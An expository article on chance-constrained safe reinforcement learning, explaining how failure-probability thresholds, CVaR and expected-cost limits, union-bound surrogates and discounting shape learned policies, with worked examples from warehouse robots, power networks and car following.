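# Chance constraints in safe reinforcement learning and how their thresholds change learned policies

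## Policies, constraints and the probability of failure

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to make a series of decisions. A designer assigns numerical rewards to outcomes, the machine tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The machine can therefore learn to cause damage if doing so earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the learned behaviour must meet regardless of reward.

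A chance constraint caps the probability of failure. For example, a designer might require that a delivery robot collide in no more than one run in a hundred. This cap, called the threshold, is usually written δ, and a smaller δ is stricter. A robot trained under a strict threshold may learn a different route from one trained under a loose threshold. Only fresh trials can show whether the trained robot actually stays within its threshold.

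### A robot in a warehouse

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse, a grid of 20 by 20 cells with blocks of shelving, in which a robot must reach a goal on the far side of a zone where people pick goods. The robot can drive straight through the picking zone, where contact ends the run, or go around it by the perimeter aisles. In the default setting, a command moves the robot to the intended cell with probability 0.90, and to the cell on the left or the right with probability 0.05 each. If a shelf is there, the robot stays put and incurs a penalty for the bump.

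The standard model for problems like this is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from five components, all of which the warehouse has:

- The *states* are the situations the robot can be in. Here they are the free cells of the map plus one crash state, 266 in all.
- The *actions* are the four moves.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every pair of state and action. They contain the slips and the chance of contact.
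- The *rewards* score each step. Arief and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed: every move costs something, depending on the floor, and a crash costs a great deal.
- The *initial distribution* gives the probability of starting in each state. The warehouse robot always starts in the same cell.

The "Markov" assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of how the robot reached that state. If the robot could see where people were standing and which way they were walking, and this affected the chance of contact, the state would have to include that information too.

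A policy is the rule that picks the next action. In its most general form, it can use everything the robot has seen so far and return probabilities over actions instead of a single action. The simplest kind always gives the same action in the same state, and a table can hold it for 266 states. With camera images or continuous positions, there are too many states for a table, so a neural network is usually used instead. Training then adjusts the network's parameters.

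An episode is one complete run of the task. In the warehouse, it ends when the robot reaches the goal, makes contact, or has made 150 moves. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Two episodes under the same policy can have different returns because the robot may slip in one and not in the other, so ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest *expected* return.

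Value functions and policy gradient methods are two common tools for that search. A value function gives the expected return from each state onwards under a given policy, so an algorithm can evaluate an action by the states it leads to as well as by its immediate reward. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly. It repeatedly runs episodes, estimates which small change to the policy's parameters would raise the expected return, and makes that change.

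### The chance-constrained problem

The obvious way to make the robot careful is to give it a large penalty for crashing. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, explain that this will generally lead the best policy to avoid crashes, but the designer who sets the penalty does not know what crash probability will result. In their example, a chemical plant explodes when the temperature or pressure goes too high. The return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to measure an explosion in the same units, particularly if it could hurt people.

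A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It is a Markov decision process with an extra part that states the safety requirement, and only the policies that meet the requirement compete for the highest return. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways of writing the requirement, among them the popular expected-cost constraint, which limits an average and not a probability. The chance-constrained version is

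$$
\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for at least one } t \in \{0,\dots,T\}\big)\ \le\ \delta .
$$

Here π is the policy, r_t and s_t are the reward and state at step t, T is the last step, and S_unsafe is the set of failure states. The left-hand side of the constraint is the violation probability, which applies to the whole episode rather than to a single step. It accounts for all the randomness in an episode, which comes from the starting state, the slips, the people in the zone, and any random choices by the policy. With δ = 0.05, the robot may fail in at most one episode in twenty over the long run.

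Among policies whose violation probability is below δ, the optimal one has the highest return, even if others are safer. There may also be no policy that meets the constraint, so Geibel and Wysotzki begin training by looking for the policy with the lowest risk, to find out whether the problem has a solution.

Many papers state the same constraint the other way up. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require that the robot remain in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ:

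$$
\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for every } t \in \{0,\dots,T\}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .
$$

If every state is either safe or unsafe, limiting the probability of failure to 0.05 is equivalent to requiring a safety probability of at least 0.95. Papers also use different letters for the bound (ω in Geibel and Wysotzki, ξ in Wachi and colleagues, Δ in Arief and colleagues), so it helps to check whether it applies to failure or safety before comparing results.

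The unsafe event can be defined by accumulated cost instead of a visit to a forbidden state. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) add up a safety cost over the episode and count a failure when the total exceeds a budget. A warehouse could use this to tolerate a few light bumps against shelves but not a dozen.

### From heating oil to reinforcement learning

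Chance constraints are much older than their use in reinforcement learning. They came from a planning problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) described the application, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) named the general method.

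In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later explained how they arrived at the chance constraint. They first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but this meant planning for weather that acted like an all-knowing enemy, which they thought unrealistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some cold spells would have produced more demand than it could supply, and it had already fallen short several times. They needed a way to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". The chance constraint let them do this by requiring a condition to hold with probability at least α, which corresponds to 1 − δ above.

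They also solved for something close to a policy in the modern sense. The unknown in their general problem is a decision rule, a function from random quantities such as demand to decisions. In the multi-period versions, the rule for each period can depend on what the planner observed in earlier periods. They also distinguished individual chance constraints, which apply to each condition separately, from joint ones, which require all the conditions to hold together with the stated probability. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) studies the mathematics of the joint kind. A cap on the probability of *any* unsafe state during an episode is a joint constraint, with one condition for each time step.

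Geibel and Wysotzki took one of their test problems from this tradition. A tank with random inflow feeds a distillation column, and the controller should hold the outflow near a target and, with a required probability, keep the tank level and the concentrations within limits at every step. Engineers had earlier solved a simpler version by assuming linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. The learning algorithm needed neither assumption because it learned from simulated episodes, but it was a heuristic with no general guarantee of finding the best policy.

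Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, called Geibel and Wysotzki's work the only work they knew of that considered chance constraints in Markov decision processes. Geibel and Wysotzki, however, cite three forerunners: a 1998 sketch by Fulkerson, Littman and Keim of planning at minimum cost with a required probability of reaching the goal, Geibel's own work of 2001, and a 2004 method by Dolgov and Durfee for limiting the probability of overrunning a resource. The field has since moved beyond tanks and small grids. Mestres and colleagues extended a training method to cover chance constraints, among others, and used it to train policies that ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

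### Why the threshold is rarely zero

A robot may have to be allowed some risk of contact with a person because, as with the oil company, a perfect record may be impossible. Ono and colleagues, who plan routes for small aircraft, point out that there is typically some probability of a disturbance large enough to push the vehicle out of the safe region. Engineers often model such disturbances with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no finite safety distance reduces the risk to exactly zero. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) makes the same point about unbounded noise in general and estimates the collision probability instead.

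Whether a route can be free of risk depends on the noise model. In the simulated warehouse, a slip moves the robot by only one cell, so a route that always stayed two cells away from every person would carry no risk, though the map may have no such route. A real robot's slips are not limited in this way. Arief and colleagues say their detour "almost eliminates" contact.

A zero-risk policy can also exist but be useless. In the warehouse model, contact happens when the robot enters an occupied cell, so a robot that never leaves its starting point is perfectly safe. If every route to the goal carries even a slight risk, δ = 0 leaves only policies that never reach the goal. Roboticists call a version of this in crowds the freezing robot problem, where the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that freezing is the extreme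 case of a problem that also appears in thinner crowds as overcautious driving, such as a car creeping across an intersection.

The threshold δ has to reflect how bad the failure is and how much must be given up to avoid it. Ono and colleagues, for example, set two thresholds for a single flight. The probability of failing to complete the itinerary must stay below 1%, while the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay below 0.0001%.

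### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

Suppose that one in ten crossings of the picking zone ends in contact. Even a designer who knows this rate cannot tell whether the next crossing will end in contact. If the designer doesn't know the rate, ten crossings without contact are only weak evidence of safety, because a zone with a 10% contact rate would produce that record about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Another thousand crossings would allow the designer to estimate the rate fairly well, but the outcome of the next crossing would still be unpredictable.

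The unpredictability of the single crossing is called aleatoric uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, according to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), it comes from random rewards, random transitions and the policy's own random choices, and it remains even with infinite data. Ignorance of the contact rate is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), more data is guaranteed to remove this uncertainty only in the limit, and only if the data covers the relevant situations and the model is flexible enough to fit them. For example, a robot that always takes the detour could drive for a year without learning anything about the picking zone.

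Uncertainty due to chance is not always easy to separate from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* cites recent doubts about whether large models can separate them cleanly. For example, a robot's slips may look random without a sensor for wet patches on the floor but be predictable with one. The distinction is still useful in practice. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) train a network that estimates, before each action of a robot arm, the risk of a later violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. A backup policy takes over if the estimated risk is too high, or if it is low but supported by little evidence.

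The threshold δ caps the true probability that a policy will violate the constraint in a future episode. This probability is fixed and reflects only randomness in the environment, so Lu and Yi use a second probability, ζ, to account for limited data. Their algorithm samples what happens after each action in each state and collects all the transition probabilities that are reasonably compatible with those samples. It accepts a policy only if the violation probability stays within δ even under the worst of these candidates. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the policy it returns has a violation probability of at most δ. ζ therefore limits the chance that misleading samples lead to an unsafe policy, and collecting more samples makes it possible to choose a smaller ζ without rejecting good policies.

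Some methods use only a probability over the possible values of the unknown model parameters. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes one such criterion, by Delage and Mannor, for choosing the policy with the best performance guarantee that holds with probability 1 − ε. It resembles a chance constraint, but because the probability isn't over episodes, a policy could meet the criterion at 95% and still crash in far more than 5% of its runs.

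## Writing down the safety requirement

To write down a safety requirement, the designer has to choose a threshold, such as δ = 0.05, and decide which event counts as a failure, how long an episode lasts and where episodes start. Two teams that both choose 0.05 can end up with very different levels of safety if they make the other decisions differently.

### The unsafe event

Some failures depend on a sequence of states rather than a single forbidden state, such as when a vehicle's average speed over the last minute is too high. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) therefore labels trajectories, or parts of them, as safe or unsafe.

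The event can also include failing to finish the task. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulate a delivery robot that must safely reach its target with probability at least 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. The best policy under the usual formulation sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long but safe route.

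In a smaller example of theirs, a machine can do nothing, which costs 0 and always fails, or try, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success probability is 25%, the cheapest policy tries in only half of the episodes and does nothing in the rest, although trying every time would succeed twice as often. The chance constraint doesn't limit what happens in the episodes that are allowed to fail, so a policy can save money in them.

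Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only the costs of successful episodes. In 1,000 simulated runs, this lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7, though the cost of unsuccessful runs may rise. Whether the change is needed depends on whether the savings from a failure have any value. Letting an office reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer afternoon saves useful energy, but an airline does not benefit from using less fuel because a plane crashed.

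### How long an episode lasts and where it starts

Suppose that a robot has a 0.001 chance of contact at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one contact in 100 steps is

$$
1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.095 ,
$$

or about 9.5%. Over the 150 moves that the warehouse robot may make, it is about 14%, and over 1,000 steps it is 63%. The same arithmetic applies to whole episodes. If each delivery fails with probability 0.05 and the robot makes 20 independent deliveries in a shift, 64% of shifts will contain a failure. A designer who cares about shifts should either define the episode as a shift or choose a much smaller δ for each delivery.

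In practice, the risks at different steps are often not independent. If the probability of being in an unsafe state is 0.1% at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one violation during an episode can be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. It is 0.1% if the same episodes are unsafe at every step, and 10% if no episode is unsafe at more than one step.

Discounting the safety cost can unintentionally shorten the horizon. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, leave the cost undiscounted in their chance-constrained problem because future threats are often as important as current ones. Lu and Yi discount it. In one of their test problems, visiting a bad state costs 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and an episode counts as a violation if its total cost exceeds 0.5. A single visit at step 13 costs 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51 and is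 a violation, but the same visit at step 14 costs about 0.49 and isn't.

The violation probability also averages over starting states. If half the episodes start beside the picking zone and fail 9% of the time, and the other half start far away and fail 1% of the time, the policy just meets δ = 0.05. The people in the zone might prefer a separate constraint for each starting area. If the floor layout also changes between episodes, δ applies to the average over layouts, so one layout may be much more dangerous than the rest.

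### Five ways to set the limit

The table compares five common requirements. C is the total safety cost of an episode, E[C] is its average over episodes, and ℓ and d are limits the designer chooses.

| Requirement | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Joint chance constraint | P(unsafe at any step) ≤ δ | Failures of any severity in a fraction δ of episodes |
| Per-step constraint | P(unsafe at step t) ≤ δₜ for every t | Risk that builds up over a long episode |
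| Expected-cost constraint | E[C] ≤ ℓ | Very costly episodes, if they are rare enough |
| Chance constraint on accumulated cost | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Costs far above d in a fraction δ of episodes |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint | CVaR(C) ≤ d | Some episodes above d, if the worst fraction δ costs at most d on average |

Unlike a per-step constraint, a joint constraint lets a policy spread its risk across the steps in any way. Per-step limits that add up to δ guarantee a violation probability of at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For δ = 0.05 and 100 steps, equal limits would be 0.0005 each. Suppose that crossing the picking zone takes five steps with a 0.8% chance of contact in each, and that the rest of the route is free of risk. The probability of contact during the crossing is about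 3.9%, so the joint constraint allows it. The per-step constraint forbids it, because each of the five steps has 16 times the permitted risk. Per-step limits make more sense when the rule applies to each moment, like a speed limit that changes along a road.

The survey by Wachi and colleagues also covers three formulations that require a cost limit to hold with probability 1, which corresponds to δ = 0. One applies to the total cost of the episode, and the other two apply at every step.

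With a limit on accumulated cost, the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left. A robot that has used up its allowance of light bumps should drive more carefully than one in the same cell that hasn't bumped anything. Lu and Yi therefore let the policy observe the remaining budget as well as the state.

### Policies with the same average cost

Suppose two policies for the warehouse robot both cause an average of €6 of damage per episode. Policy A causes €30 of damage in 20% of episodes, policy B causes €300 in 2% of episodes, and neither causes any damage in the rest. An expected-cost constraint would accept both or reject both. But if the budget is €20 per episode, A exceeds it in 20% of episodes and B in 2%, so with δ = 0.05 only B meets the chance constraint.

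This does not necessarily make B the better policy, because its rare failures cost ten times as much. Conditional value at risk accounts for this by averaging the cost over the worst fraction of episodes. For the worst 5%, the average is €30 under policy A. Under policy B, the worst 5% consists of the 2% of episodes that cost €300 and another 3% that cost nothing, so the average is €120. Neither policy would meet a €20 limit on this average.

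The formal definition, for a worst fraction δ, is

$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_{\delta}(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\right\}.
$$

Here η is a trial cost level, and the second term adds the average excess over that level, divided by δ. Setting η to the *value at risk*, the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most δ, gives the minimum. Requiring the value at risk to be at most d is the same as requiring P(C > d) ≤ δ. The average of the worst episodes can't be lower than the level where they begin, so CVaR is at least as large as the value at risk. A policy that meets CVaR ≤ d therefore also meets the chance constraint.

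Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used this relationship to choose investment portfolios, because minimising CVaR also keeps the value at risk low. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, later showed that the CVaR constraint is the least restrictive in a general class of constraints that guarantee the chance constraint is met and are easier to optimise under. Their result assumes that the underlying problem is convex, but neural network training generally isn't. Depending on the paper, CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes may be written with level 0.05 or 0.95.

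Chow and colleagues recommend value at risk, and therefore a chance constraint, when there is a well-defined failure state such as a collision. CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity, as financial losses do. If every failure costs 1 and every other episode costs 0, requiring CVaR ≤ d (with d below 1) only tightens the chance constraint's threshold from δ to δd.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this problem in policies trained by five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. Each policy had a budget of 25 for its average cost per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. Constrained policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that limits expected cost, had an average cost of 19 on one task, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

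That was the only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they reported in which the average cost was within budget. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms on the same task. The result is one clear case in which the average cost was acceptable although some episodes had very high costs, but it does not show how common such cases are. The tail average of 139 also does not show how many episodes exceeded the cost budget of 25.

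### Guaranteeing a probability with an average

An expected-cost constraint can guarantee a chance constraint if its limit is low enough. The argument uses Markov's inequality and requires only that the cost is never negative. Every episode that violates the budget contributes more than d to the average, and the other episodes contribute at least zero. The average is therefore at least d times the violation probability:

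$$
\mathbb{E}[C]\ \ge\ d\,\mathbb{P}(C>d)
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\mathbb{P}(C>d)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.
$$

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative cost C exceeds the budget d with probability at most E[C]/d. If the designer requires E[C] ≤ δd, this bound is at most δ, so the chance constraint holds. For a budget of €20 and δ = 0.05, the average cost would have to be at most €1.

This conservative limit rejects many policies that meet the chance constraint. Markov's inequality is close to exact only when every violation costs barely more than d and every other episode costs nothing. It gives an upper bound of 30% on the violation probabilities of policies A and B, while the true values are 20% and 2%. Policy B fails the €1 limit because its violations go so far over budget. A policy that causes €2 of damage in every episode would also fail, although it never goes over budget.

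The limit is strict enough to guarantee the CVaR constraint too. The worst 5% of episodes contribute 5% of their average cost to the overall average, so if the overall average is at most €1, theirs is at most €20.

Including the variance of the cost sometimes gives a better bound. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality, which for an average μ below d and a variance σ² is

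$$
\mathbb{P}(C\ge d)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.
$$

The policy that always costs €2 has no variance, so the bound is zero and the policy passes. For A and B, the bounds are 42% and 90% respectively, both worse than Markov's 30%. Cantelli's inequality holds for costs of either sign and doesn't use the fact that damage can't be negative. Tangri and Calliess point out that their constraint is stricter than the corresponding CVaR constraint, which is stricter than the chance constraint.

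An expected-cost constraint can also match a chance constraint exactly. If an episode has a cost of 1 when it violates the requirement and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the violation probability. A cost for each unsafe step is easier to use in training, but it counts an episode with several unsafe steps more than once.

### What the average-cost limit gave up in a power network

The loss in return from the stricter limit depends on the problem. Lu and Yi measured this loss in a simulation of a battery attached to the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test model of a small power network with 14 connection points. At each step, the policy uses the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand to choose whether to charge the battery, discharge it or leave it idle. The reward reflects the operating benefit, and the safety cost measures the overload on the most heavily loaded power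 line.

The chance constraint allowed the total discounted overload to exceed d = 0.30 in at most δ = 0.15 of episodes. By Markov's inequality, an average overload of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 is enough to guarantee this. There were 145 candidate policies: 144 simple rules that charge or discharge at set levels of charge and demand, and one that always leaves the battery idle. Using the true transition probabilities, Lu and Yi found the best policy under each constraint:

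| Constraint | Best return |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint, one fixed policy | 4.46376 |
| Average-cost limit, random choice of policy at the start of each episode | 4.45525 |
| Average-cost limit, one fixed policy | 4.45213 |

The average-cost limit excluded some policies that met the chance constraint, including the best one, because their average overload was above 0.045. This reduced the return by only 0.00851, or about 0.2%, because other policies within the limit performed almost as well. The comparison slightly favours the average-cost limit, since only that version could choose between policies at random. The rewards were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a 0.2% loss of return does not mean a 0.2% rise in operating costs.

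The stricter limit also required more data when the algorithms had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the chance-constrained algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials. With 10,000 samples per pair, the average-cost version still could not confirm that any policy met its limit, and it first returned policies at 20,000.

The loss in return was much larger in an artificial problem where visits to the bad state stopped counting as violations after step 13. The best policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.40376, while the average-cost version reached 3.90793, about 11% less, even with 8 million samples per pair. In this problem, an early visit to the bad state has a cost of nearly twice the budget, and a late visit adds to the average cost without being a violation, so the average cost is a poor guide to the violation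 probability.

### How sure the designer needs to be

A requirement for the warehouse robot might now read: from its usual starting cell, the robot makes contact with a person in at most 5% of episodes of up to 150 moves. Nobody can observe that percentage directly. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a specification should also state a required confidence, because reinforcement learning relies on a finite amount of data. Their specifications set a minimum probability that an episode is safe, to account for chance in the environment, and a minimum confidence that the policy achieves that probability, to account for gaps in the tester's knowledge.

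Suppose the robot makes contact in 2 of 100 test episodes. The observed rate of 2% is well below the threshold, but a policy with a true rate of 5% would do at least this well about 12% of the time. This evidence is enough to accept the policy at 85% confidence, but 95% confidence would require more episodes. If the specification doesn't state a confidence level, two testers can disagree about whether the policy passed, even with the same results.

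Belzner and Wirsing require the same confidence to reject a policy as to accept it, so their test continues until the confidence is high enough to do one or the other. Lu and Yi's algorithms can instead return "unresolved" if the data are insufficient to confirm that a policy is safe.

A high confidence level does not make up for a wrong model of the environment. According to the Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization*, requiring a condition to hold with probability 0.999 is meaningless unless the designer is sure about the distribution's tails, its rare and extreme outcomes. A million simulated episodes can establish with great confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one in a thousand simulated runs, but the real failure rate may be much higher if large slips are more common on the real floor than in the simulator.

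## Turning a failure probability into a training signal

A policy gradient method improves a policy through small changes to its parameters, so it needs a way to identify which changes would lower the violation probability. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that this is hard because the transition probabilities are unknown in reinforcement learning. The designer can estimate the violation probability by running episodes, but the estimate doesn't show how to change the policy to reduce it.

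The constraint is difficult to train on partly because it depends on the whole trajectory. The return is a sum of per-step rewards, so an algorithm can evaluate each step separately. The violation probability doesn't split up this way, because an episode is safe only if all its states are safe, and further unsafe states after the first make no difference.

The signal also carries little information, only one bit per episode. If the warehouse robot makes contact in 5% of its episodes, about 36% of 20-episode batches will contain no contact, and those batches give no information about what causes it. When an episode does end in contact, the bit doesn't identify which of up to 150 moves caused it.

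Researchers have turned a failure probability into a training signal by replacing the probability with a sum over steps, by estimating the gradient of the probability itself, and by adding the remaining safety budget to the state.

### Charging for each unsafe step

Let Uₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The violation probability is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps, by a rule called the union bound or Boole's inequality:

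$$
\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe at any step})\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}(s_t\ \text{unsafe})\ =\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}U_t\right].
$$

The right-hand side is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. If training keeps this average at or below δ, the chance constraint also holds. Standard algorithms can handle this limit because it is an expected-cost constraint. It is called a surrogate constraint because it is easier to handle and stands in for the chance constraint during training.

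Mestres and colleagues write the surrogate as a charge for each step, by dividing δ equally among the T + 1 steps:

$$
\text{charge}(s_t)=
\begin{cases}
1-\dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe},\\[2mm]
-\dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe}.
\end{cases}
$$

The average total penalty per episode must be at most zero. With episodes of T = 100 steps and an allowed failure probability of δ = 0.05, each unsafe step adds 0.9995 to the total and each safe step subtracts 0.0005. An episode therefore totals −0.05 with no unsafe steps and 0.95 with one. If no episode has more than one unsafe step, the average is at most zero exactly when at most 5% of episodes fail, so the surrogate matches the chance constraint.

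Paternain and colleagues had already proved the undiscounted guarantee in a different form. They require the probability of being safe, averaged over all steps, to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), or 0.9995 in the example. An average of 0.95 would be too low, because a policy could then spend 5 of its 101 steps in unsafe states in every episode. They also show that the stricter problem has a solution if some policy has a violation probability of at most δ/(T + 1), about 0.05% here. Policies that fail more often can still satisfy the constraint if their failures are brief.

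In the warehouse, the first contact ends the episode, so no episode contains more than one unsafe step. But an episode that ends early also collects fewer credits, which makes the constraint stricter than intended unless the training code adds the credits for the missing steps. For example, if the average episode lasts half the maximum number of steps, the constraint may allow failure in only 2.5% of episodes instead of 5%.

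### The effect of discounting

Training algorithms often discount later costs, which weakens the guarantee because late unsafe steps count for less. The discounted surrogate requires

$$
\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}U_t\right]\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}.
$$

Every weight on the left is at least γᵀ, so the average number of unsafe steps is at most the right-hand side divided by γᵀ. Mestres and colleagues use this to show that

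$$
\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe at any step})\ \le\ \delta\,\kappa,
\qquad
\kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.
$$

For T = 100 and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.72, so a designer who asks for δ = 0.05 is guaranteed only that the failure probability is at most 0.086. A policy that fails only at the last step can reach this bound, failing in 8.6% of episodes. If it failed only at the first step, the same constraint would allow failures in only 3.2% of episodes. Training can therefore satisfy the surrogate by postponing failures without preventing them.

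The problem grows quickly with episode length. For T = 1,000 and the same discount factor, κ is about 2,300, so the bound on the probability is far above 1 and provides no guarantee.

Dividing the credit for a safe step by κ fixes this. In the 101-step example, the credit falls from 0.000495 to 0.000287, which restores the guarantee of 0.05 but makes the constraint more conservative. Mestres and colleagues still preferred to discount, because discounting combined with a smoothed version of the charge worked better in their experiments.

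For tasks without a fixed end, Paternain and colleagues guarantee safety only up to a time that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a guarantee for the first 100 steps requires the discounted average probability of being unsafe to stay below about 0.00018. After step 100, the violation probability may rise above δ.

### How much caution the surrogate adds

The surrogate counts every unsafe step, so it can be much stricter than the chance constraint. If every failed episode had ten unsafe steps, a policy could fail in at most 0.5% of episodes under the surrogate with δ = 0.05.

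The bound is exact if no episode has more than one unsafe step, and loosest if the same episodes are unsafe at every step. Ono and colleagues also consider independent failures, for which the bound is only slightly loose. With δ = 0.05 divided equally among 101 steps, the true violation probability is about 4.9%. They expect most practical problems to be close to the exact case, because hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually mean hitting one at other steps.

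Failures that last for a while don't fit that description. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) simulate a car that should follow another car closely while keeping a gap of more than 2 metres. The constraint covers 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and a car that gets too close may stay too close for many of them. The table below compares three of the methods they tested. The direct method is their own. The predictive controller plans ahead using a model of the cars and handles the joint constraint with the union bound.

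| Method | Safety when 90% was required | Return | Safety when 99.9% was required | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, trained as in Paternain and colleagues | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
| Predictive controller with the union bound | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
| Direct method | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |

The surrogate is probably not the only reason for the 99.72% safety rate, although Peng and colleagues attribute the rate to it. When δ = 0.1, the surrogate allows an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. Only 0.28% of episodes failed, so the policy would have used up this allowance only if failed episodes averaged about 36 unsafe steps out of 80. The same method also reached nearly the same safety level when the requirement was 99.9%, which it failed to meet. At least some of the shortfall in return must therefore come from the training, which did not use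 a model of the cars as the other two methods did. The predictive controller is a fairer comparison. It was also much safer than the 90% requirement, and its return was 13% below that of the direct method.

The direct method still uses the sum of unsafe steps, but only to set the direction of each update. At each update, it simulates 8,192 trajectories and measures the fraction that is safe. If that fraction is below the requirement, the update pushes the average number of unsafe steps down, more strongly when the shortfall is larger. Once enough trajectories are safe, the push stops, even if the sum is still above δ. This removes most of the excess caution, but it requires a good model for the simulations. The direction can also be poor, because shortening a failure from ten steps to five reduces the sum without making the episode safe.

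### Spending risk where it is most useful

A joint constraint does not specify where in the episode the risk should fall. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that must reach the goal as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere satisfies the constraint, but a better driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays further away on the straight, where being close saves no time.

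They call this risk allocation. The planner gives each individual constraint i its own limit δᵢ and chooses the limits together with the path, subject to

$$
\mathbb{P}(\text{constraint } i \text{ fails})\le\delta_i\ \text{ for every } i,
\qquad
\sum_i \delta_i\le\delta .
$$

The joint constraint then holds by the union bound. If the car's position error is normally distributed, each limit translates into a minimum distance from the wall. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 cm at each of ten steps, one of which is at the corner. Equal limits of 0.01% require the planned path to stay 37.2 cm from the wall throughout. If the corner instead gets 0.055% and the other nine steps get 0.005% each, the total is still 0.1%, but the required distance falls by almost 5 cm at the corner, to 32.6 cm, and rises by less than 2 cm elsewhere, to 38.9 cm.

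Recent work on predictive control still uses the same decomposition. For example, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) presents a method that chooses the individual limits while the controller is running.

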